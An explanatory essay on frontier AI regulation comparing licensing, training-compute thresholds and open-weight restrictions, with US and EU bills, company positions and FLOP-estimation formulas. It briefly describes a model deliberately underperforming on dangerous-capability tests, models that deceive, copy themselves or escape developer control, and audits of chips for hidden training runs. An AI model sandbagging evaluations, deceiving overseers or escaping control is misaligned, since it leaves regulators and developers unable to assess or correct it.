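# Licensing, Compute Thresholds and Open-Weight Rules as the Basis of Frontier AI Governance

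## What a frontier AI law has to decide

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, executive orders and proposals through which governments try to limit the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three rules have drawn most of the attention. A licensing rule requires a company to get official permission before it trains, uses, releases or exports a model. A compute threshold applies legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. An open-weight rule restricts the publication of a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Supporters of each want it to be the rule on which the rest of the regime depends. The three do different jobs, and a legislature could put all of them into one act.

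### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that represent the strength of those connections. To train the network, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

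Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The figure counts operations over the whole training run, not operations per second. Inference compute is the amount a finished model uses when it answers or acts. It matters more than it used to because developers now get better results by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it replies.

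An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. (Open source is a stricter term that normally covers the code and training data too.) The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through its own service or chosen partners. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the service, but it has none of these powers over a copy on somebody else's computer.

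A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including abilities its developer does not want it to have, such as planning a break-in to a computer network. Some evaluations resemble exams. Others are uplift studies, in which researchers give one group of people the model and another group only an alternative, such as the internet, and compare how well they do. A law uses a capability threshold when it attaches duties to the result of such a test.

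The word "frontier" still needs a definition. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, but that phrase is too vague for a court to apply easily, and people who have tried to make it more precise disagree. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable models that we have good reason to think might pose severe risks to public safety. They admitted that they did not yet have a definition precise enough for binding rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable ones. Its eight examples from March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which are far from the frontier at the end of 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written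 by Chinese and foreign companies and institutes, also defines the term by capability, with no fixed figure for compute, and extends it to agents and robots that run on such models.

A law that defines frontier models by their rank against other models would stop covering a two-year-old model once enough better ones exist, even if it can still help someone build a weapon. A definition based on danger would keep that model covered.

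### Four questions

Any frontier AI law has to decide whom it covers, what they must do and when, and who judges whether they have done it.

Coverage usually depends on a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies heavier duties to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can measure the developer (such as revenue or number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model's abilities (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws) or its impact (such as how many businesses use it). Other fields of law use all four kinds. American workplace-safety rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping, air-pollution permits depend on the tons a plant emits, children's products must pass a laboratory test for lead, and the European Union's rules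 for online platforms tighten at 45 million monthly users.

A legislature also has to choose which businesses in the supply chain the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington research institute CSIS, shows how much this choice can vary. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors. S.B. 53, which California adopted, covers only developers.

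The frameworks agree more on what developers must do. In all nine, the developer must write a safety plan, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, take measures against the risks, and publish the plan, at least in redacted form. The disputes are over heavier duties. Legislators in New York and California put a requirement for outside evaluators into drafts but removed it before the bills were signed, while Illinois kept one. The newer bills omit the power to order a full shutdown of a model, which was among the most controversial parts of S.B. 1047.

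A frontier AI law has to decide when to step in. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership, in which Microsoft could need a license for the data center, and OpenAI could need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The argument for starting with the data center is that if its security is poor, a rival state can steal the model before anyone has applied to release it. Between training and release, a company may use the new model for its own work, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about systems at this stage. The law can also wait until harm has occurred and then make someone pay for it.

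The point at which rules begin to apply limits which thresholds a law can use. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user counts only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is hard to hold a developer to rules about its training data if it learns only after the model is in use that those rules apply.

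A frontier AI law also has to establish who decides whether a developer is covered. If companies decide for themselves, many may conclude that they are not, a problem that Bommasani and colleagues trace to an earlier AI rule in New York. The EU instead gave its AI Office the power to designate a model as risky even when its compute falls below the legal threshold. According to CSIS, a draft of S.B. 53 contained a weaker version that would have let California's attorney general propose covering smaller developers but required the legislature to pass a new law to do so. Smith considers three options for running an American license, without choosing one: the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls; the Energy Department, which has the national laboratories and guards nuclear secrets; and a new agency.

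### A license and its neighbors

People use the word "license" loosely in this debate, but *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from registration and disclosure. A license authorizes something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, for example, a vaccine maker may not sell a vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed its studies and agreed. Registration is a filing with the government and is more of a formality. People who act for foreign principals, for example, must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to do so. Disclosure sends information to the public.

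An audit is an independent check of a company's systems or records against stated requirements, so it is of little use until someone has written those requirements. Liability makes whoever is responsible for damage pay for it afterward. With AI, it is often unclear who is responsible, because one company builds the model and another builds it into a product, and Guha and colleagues see no obvious way to divide liability between them.

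These categories overlap. American pesticide "registration" is effectively a license, because it requires weighing costs and benefits before approval. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a less obvious case, a registration scheme that Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data went into their most advanced models, which tests they had run, and what they knew about the risks. They would not have to meet any standard, but commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. If a serious danger came to light, the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, a power Hadfield calls an "off-switch".

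A registry with that power begins to look like a license that every applicant gets and any holder can lose. One difference is that only a licensing official may turn down a complete and honest application.

### One invented model under each rule

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that will take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is large but not extraordinary. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP as of May 2026, and three above that. The model turns out to be strong at cyber tasks, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and the company wants to publish the weights. The rule in force determines what the company may do.

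| Rule taken alone | Train the model | Sell access as a closed service | Publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, with duties | Yes, with duties | Yes, with duties |
| Threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| License to train | Only with permission | Yes, after licensed training | Yes, after licensed training |
| License to release | Yes | Only with permission | Only with permission |
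| Open-weight restriction | Yes | Yes | No, or only on conditions |

Under a compute threshold, whether the law covers the model depends on where the legislature sets the line. The model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below California's 10²⁶, and the company can work this out before it rents any chips. The model's cyber ability and the company's plan to publish don't affect the count. Even under the lower threshold, whether the company may release the model depends on the duties the legislature has attached. If these are the common ones, the company may publish unless it cannot reconcile publishing with its duty to reduce the risk.

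A licensing law requires a company to get an official's approval, and what the official knows depends on whether approval comes before training or before release. Before training, no one can measure the model's cyber ability, so the official can judge only the company's security, plans and record. Before release, the official has test results and can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Smith suggests, as one condition, that the developer monitor what users ask the model and what it answers. The company could do that for a closed service but not for weights that strangers run on their own machines, so an official who insists on monitoring in effect forbids publishing the weights, even if the law has no rule about open weights.

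Under an open-weight restriction, the company can train the model, use it internally and sell access to it without asking for permission. The restriction applies only if the company plans to publish the weights. If the company drops that plan, the restriction no longer applies, even though the model is just as good at finding exploitable flaws and paying customers can try to use that skill.

A law can combine licensing, a compute threshold and an open-weight rule. For example, a legislature could require a license to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would determine which models the law covers, the open-weight rule would specify that it regulates publishing their weights, and the licensing rule would require developers to get permission first. Licensing needs some kind of threshold anyway, because officials would otherwise receive more applications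 than they could handle. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 120,000 of them when Guha and colleagues wrote.

### The harms at issue

Most of these proposals respond to two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Loss of control is when AI systems come to act outside anyone's control. The evidence on this is thinner, and the World Internet Conference says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks of this kind are insufficiently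 understood.

American state bills concentrate on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement, and most now add loss of control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, as CSIS shows. When a law should apply depends partly on which of these harms the legislature wants to prevent. Outsiders can misuse a model only after the developer gives them access or someone steals it. But a model could escape its developer's control inside the company before any release, when neither a release license nor an open-weight restriction would apply.

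### Events from 2023 to December 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing to the US Senate. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and in November governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul safety commitments. The EU enacted its AI Act in June, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047 in September. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and President Trump rescinded Biden's order. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July, and Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September. In December New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal framework to displace such laws. In April Anthropic released its Mythos model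 on a restricted basis. In June, as CSIS records, Trump set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to models before release, and the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. By early December members of Congress had put forward three competing proposals to regulate frontier AI.

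## The case for requiring a license

A licensing law requires a company to get official approval before it acts, whereas most laws punish wrongdoing afterward. The idea reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities." According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman also asked for independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified at the same hearing, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs.

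Altman had in mind future models approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). *Frontier AI Regulation* likewise reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. The case for licensing was therefore always conditional, and the condition now looks much closer to being met. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had placed at its own "critical" level for cyber capability.

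### How a license would work

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Congress never passed, has the most detailed procedure of the early American proposals. Its trigger, the test for who has to apply, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, if people in the United States could use them and they were either general-purpose or designed for work in areas such as biology, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. Altman had told the senators that compute was the easiest trigger but that a model's abilities would be a more accurate one, and he suggested covering any model that could help create new biological agents.

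The developer would then notify a new office in the Commerce Department and send it the results of an evaluation that the office designed and the developer ran. The bill required the results to show how much the model added to what a person could do without it. Marcus and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wanted a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A developer who submits one has to report the scores and explain why the tests are good enough.

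Next, the official needs a standard for approval, and the advocates disagreed on what it should be. Altman wanted pass-or-fail tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Marcus wanted the developer to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Under the 2024 bill, the standard was whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model that helped medical researchers greatly and a bioterrorist slightly might meet Marcus's standard and fail Altman's.

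An official can also approve a model with conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives the example of an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. Its developer might have to check customers' identities, limit fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and monitor use closely. If the tests find no severe risk but leave a lot of uncertainty, the developer might have to restrict who receives the weights and spend 12 months monitoring for problems. After release, the developer would do a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because users discover abilities that testers missed.

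The last step is suspension. When Senator Lindsey Graham said that the agency should be able to take a license away, Altman agreed. The 2024 bill had no procedure for withdrawing a model already on the market, but it let the office prohibit a release. The company could demand an explanation, ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each stage could take about 90 days, so a company that lost every time would wait about nine months. That is a long time in an industry where, by Belfield's estimate, a leading company does one or two frontier training runs a year. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

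The 2024 bill created a veto rather than a true license. The office "may" review a model after receiving notice, and the ban applies only to models the office has prohibited. The difference matters most when the office has too few staff, because developers can release models it hasn't yet reviewed, whereas under a true license they would have to wait for approval.

### What to license

The most familiar option is to require a license for release, but this doesn't address theft or internal use before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that developers have outside workers try new models, so it is hard to say when release begins. Some models may also never be sold, if the developer uses them to produce inventions and sells those instead.

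A license for the training run would apply earlier, as a few rules in other fields do. In the United States, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register, assess security risks and accept inspections. An AI developer might have to protect its systems against theft and assess the risks before it starts training, though the official would still be judging a forecast of those risks. Belfield expects such approvals to develop gradually from a simple duty to notify the government.

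Smith suggests requiring only one approval, a license to release the model, which would depend on how the company trained it. A company that hopes to sell its model would then follow the training rules from the start. This would not help if someone had already stolen the model, and it would give the government no leverage over a company that never plans to release one.

Another option is to license the developer. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed making a license conditional on the company's programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. One license could cover many models, but a company that lost it would lose its whole business, so an agency might hesitate to revoke it over a single bad model.

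The data center is the hardest part of the process to hide. The 2024 bill would have required owners to report any data center that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, though it would not have required a license for one. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Data centers run below their theoretical maximum, but one of this size could still train a covered model within weeks. Belfield would add audits and describes a technical check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what work it is doing. Officials also cannot tell from how well a data center is run whether a model trained there is dangerous. Belfield concedes that the whole approach would be much less attractive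 if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

### The argument and the replies to it

One of the four premises of the argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be undone. The worst case in *Frontier AI Regulation* is an assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture, causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID, which no recall or court judgment would reverse. But most of the harm that people do with AI is far less severe, and the developer of a closed model can correct or withdraw it. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because a drug that arrives a year late cannot help patients who have already died. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that a decision about release should count the benefits, including the help that safe models could give to defenders. So this premise supports licensing only for models whose worst plausible outcome is catastrophic,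 and only if the licensing agency decides quickly.

Another premise is that developers know more about their models than the public does and do not bear all the harm their models cause. But developers also know more than the officials who would license them. Smith admits that machine-learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia and that the federal government lacks it. Licensing at least puts the burden of proof on the better-informed side, since the company has to show that it looked properly for flaws and the official does not have to find them. An agency would still need people who can recognize a bad answer, and whether it could hire enough of them is an open question.

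Advocates also argue that liability comes too late, a point Smith makes. They add that the damage could exceed what a company can pay, which is an old argument in the economics of law. For example, suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs $1 billion, the company saves money by leaving it out, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected damage.

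A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. For smaller harms, the premise that developers could not pay damages is weak, because the leading developers are rich enough to do so. Liability and licensing are also compatible, and Blumenthal and Hawley wanted both a license and a right for victims to sue.

The remaining premise is that companies will produce better safety evidence if they cannot release a model without it. This is probably true, but a law can require the evidence without requiring permission. It could make all developers submit to government tests but let them decide whether to release their models. If the results are bad or unclear, a licensing agency can hold a model back until there is better evidence that it is safe, whereas under mandatory testing the company can release it anyway.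 The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how often tests will be inconclusive and how bad the worst mistakes could be. In 2024 Smith described the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy, with developers still discovering safety problems after release. Advocates of licensing see this as a reason to hold uncertain models back, while opponents object that officials would be refusing permission on the basis of tests that provide little information.

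### From licensing to testing, 2023 to 2025

Others besides Altman and Marcus suggested licensing in 2023. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, its executive director told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness at the Senate hearing, preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, but even she said some tools might "potentially" need a license.

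Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023. Two years later Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The bill would have required developers to join an Energy Department testing program and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not have released its model. But the bill set no passing standard, so a developer could still have released a model that performed very badly in the tests.

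| Proposal | What it covers | Who runs it | What can block a release | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Models above a capability threshold, or a compute threshold as the easier option | A new agency | Failing set safety tests | Loss of the license |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | An independent oversight body | Lack of the required safety programs | Action by the oversight body, and private lawsuits |
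| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | General-purpose and certain specialized models above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | Weapons or cyber risks that the developer has not reduced enough | Fines of up to $1 million a day, and up to ten years in prison |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | All models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Refusal to take part in testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day |

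The 2025 bill was stricter than the 2024 bill in some ways. Its minimum fine was a million dollars a day, which had been the maximum in the earlier bill. The 2024 bill covered only weapons and cyber risks, while the tests in the 2025 bill would also have covered loss of control, deception by the model, and damage to civil liberties and labor markets. The 2025 bill also set no deadline for the tests. If "taking part" meant waiting for them to finish, a slow department could have delayed a release even though it had no power to refuse one.

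Hawley and Blumenthal had only postponed licensing. Their bill would have given the Energy Department 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements based on the test results. The program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Postponing licensing is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody yet knows what a license should require, but it would have left the government unable to stop a dangerous release in the meantime.

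### What the early advocates say now

Altman changed position most visibly. When a senator asked in May 2025 how licensing would affect the race for global leadership in AI, Altman replied that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that Altman and the other executives at that hearing wanted a hands-off approach. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called the change an about-face. Altman had already warned in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China move ahead, but he gave that worry much more weight by 2025.

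In June 2026 Altman asked Congress to reject mandatory approval and to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department, including on scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September OpenAI wanted binding rules again, and its requests included independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later Altman said that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). The company has also endorsed a bill that would require AI developers to undergo third-party safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

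OpenAI's position in late 2026 is therefore somewhere between its positions of 2023 and 2025. The "gate" is a license if an official decides whether a model may pass, but it is closer to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 if the developer only has to complete the tests. Some legislators want to require official approval, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do so before the release of an advanced model.

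The Trump administration had begun to approve models without a licensing law. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The official scheme is voluntary and gives the government up to 30 days with a model. According to Axios, the White House does not plan to publish the framework behind it.

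This gives advocates of licensing an argument they lacked in 2023. The 2024 bill would have given a company that disliked a decision written reasons, a deadline and an appeal. Under an unpublished scheme, a company cannot be sure of any of these, and it may not feel free to refuse a request from the White House. If some form of government approval is going to exist anyway, a statute at least lets the public see the rules. The counterargument is that a statute would make the power permanent and easier to abuse.

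### Does licensing protect the leading companies?

The most common objection is that licensing helps the leading companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams that new competitors can't. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced this criticism for supporting regulation. Some advocates share the concern. Marcus warned the Senate in 2023 about rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it", and Smith worried that complicated requirements could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

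Altman answered this objection at the hearing by proposing to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and to leave start-ups, researchers and open-source projects alone. A high threshold largely achieves this. Belfield expects frontier rules to apply to five to ten of the world's largest companies, and argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. Belfield gives no dollar figures, but the claim is plausible. If an application cost $10 million to prepare, it would add about 3 percent to the cost of a model that took $300 million to develop. Few models would be covered, too, since Epoch AI counts only three above 10²⁶ FLOP. The objection is stronger against the 2023 framework, which would have covered facial recognition and other high-risk uses, where many small companies work.

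Waiting for a license could cost a developer more than the paperwork. A new company that spends $50 million a month and has no other product would spend $150 million during a 90-day review, while an established rival could cover its expenses with income from its existing models. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes subsidies to help smaller developers comply, but a short deadline for the review would probably help them more.

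The bills' definitions are a bigger problem for the reply. The 2024 bill declared that new rules should not keep new entrants out, yet counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer. The 2025 bill included anyone who "substantially modifies" one. So a ten-person company that adapted a very large open-weight model and offered the result to customers could have had the same duties as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it. A count of the companies that can afford a frontier training run leaves out all the companies that only adapt such models. A legislature could fix this by exempting small modifications, but it would then need a rule for modifications that make a model more dangerous.

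Altman's record fits poorly with the simplest version of the charge, that licensing is a plan by the leading companies to shut out competitors, because by 2025 he opposed licensing even though OpenAI was still a leader. But a rule can protect incumbents whether or not they asked for it. At the 2023 hearing, Altman said that having a small number of leading companies has some advantages, since the government has fewer to watch. Marcus replied that it was frightening to let a handful of companies shape what people believe. Licensing would make the leading companies easier to supervise, but it may also help keep their number small.

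## The case for training-compute thresholds

A licensing agency has to know which companies must apply, and the Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 both set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Several laws now use a similar threshold without requiring a license. A developer that exceeds the threshold has to notify an authority, test its model or publish a safety plan, but it can release the model without approval. Most defenders of these laws think compute is the best available way to decide which few models deserve a closer look, even though they don't think it measures danger.

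### How to estimate training compute

Large language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, almost all of them weights. For each token in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training algorithm then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. If C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then

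C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, is one of them. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

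A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the active parameters do any work on a given token, so P is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

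DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as much training compute as Llama, and the two models fall on different sides of the EU's main threshold. Anyone who put all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and wrongly conclude that it took more compute than Llama.

| Legal line | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP: general-purpose model (EU) | Above | Above |
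| 10²⁵ FLOP: presumed systemic risk (EU) | Above | Below |
| 10²⁶ FLOP: frontier model (California, New York, Illinois) | Below | Below |

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at half that speed, they perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

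The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30 percent. An error of that size would not move Llama or DeepSeek-V3 across any threshold in the table. It matters only for models close to a threshold, such as one whose developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### Why advocates choose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues) make the fullest case for thresholds. Both start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as developers increase training compute. Better prediction usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each of these relationships is approximate, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Their case depends at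 least as much on practical advantages.

One advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate compute in advance, so a law can require strong security from the first day of training. The EU's rules require a developer to make this estimate before its main training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training will take months.

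Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a model may have seen the test questions during training, that small changes in wording can alter its score, and that evaluators may choose different tests. A developer could even train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities without removing those abilities. If a developer instead cuts training compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model, which is what a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would want.

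Outsiders can also check how much training compute a developer declares. Cloud companies bill for chip time, so they can confirm how much a customer used without seeing its data or designs. Suppose a developer declares 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, on H100 chips running at half their peak speed. That should take about 21 million chip-hours. If the invoices show 40 million, an authority has reason to ask whether the chips ran very inefficiently or the developer did something it has not declared.

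This check works less well when the developer owns its data centers, because no outside company sends it a bill. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that companies might account for their compute in creative ways, and that data centers could move to countries with looser rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considers monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers as further ways to find undeclared training.

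The last advantage is that a threshold leaves most small developers alone, because large amounts of compute are expensive. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler put the final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. This is a good argument for the American threshold of 10²⁶ but a weaker one for the European threshold of 10²⁵, since plenty of start-ups can raise $7 million. It also gets weaker with time, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $2 million by 2028.

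### The laws that use a threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. The AI Act and three state measures followed.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Operations used in training | Tell the government about training, safety-test results and the security of the weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
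| EU AI Act, with the Commission's 2025 guidelines | 10²³ for basic duties; 10²⁵ for systemic-risk duties | For the 10²⁵ line, all compute that adds to the model's abilities, with listed exceptions | Above 10²⁵: notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California S.B. 53 | 10²⁶ | Original training, plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Publish reports on new models; report safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
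| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Operations used in training | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Signed in December 2025 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | 10²⁶ | Operations used in training | Similar to New York's, plus independent audits of large developers | Passed in 2026; awaiting the governor's signature in June |

The state measures also use a revenue test to determine which developers have heavier duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, violations can cost up to $1 million each in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. The EU maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, but Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed the 10²⁵ compute threshold as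 in force that September.

Heim and Koessler recommend pairing stricter duties with a higher threshold, so that a heavy burden falls on fewer models. Yet the EU's threshold is a tenth of the American states', and the EU asks more of the developers above it. This does not prove that the EU's threshold is wrong, because the right number also depends on how much risk a legislature will accept. But the EU has more to lose from a badly placed threshold than California does.

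### What counts as training

The formula above covers pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that laws should count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. The highest figure they knew of for a language model was 14 percent. They also thought it impractical to recalculate a model's compute every time someone adjusted it.

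Heim has since changed position. In 2025, Heim, Erben and colleagues recommended counting by default all compute that directly updates the parameters of the released model. In the meantime, reasoning models had appeared, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, so a counting method written into a statute may quickly become outdated.

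The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model). A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute used for all 100. It need not count the compute behind synthetic data that anyone can download, because it may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments is also excluded. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total, although distillation can give the smaller model abilities that this total does not reflect.

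The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, but their general rule, which counts compute used to update the model's parameters, covers it. The reasoning about synthetic data implies that compute used to generate the model's attempts also counts, including failed attempts. Compute used to train a separate model that grades those attempts does not count.

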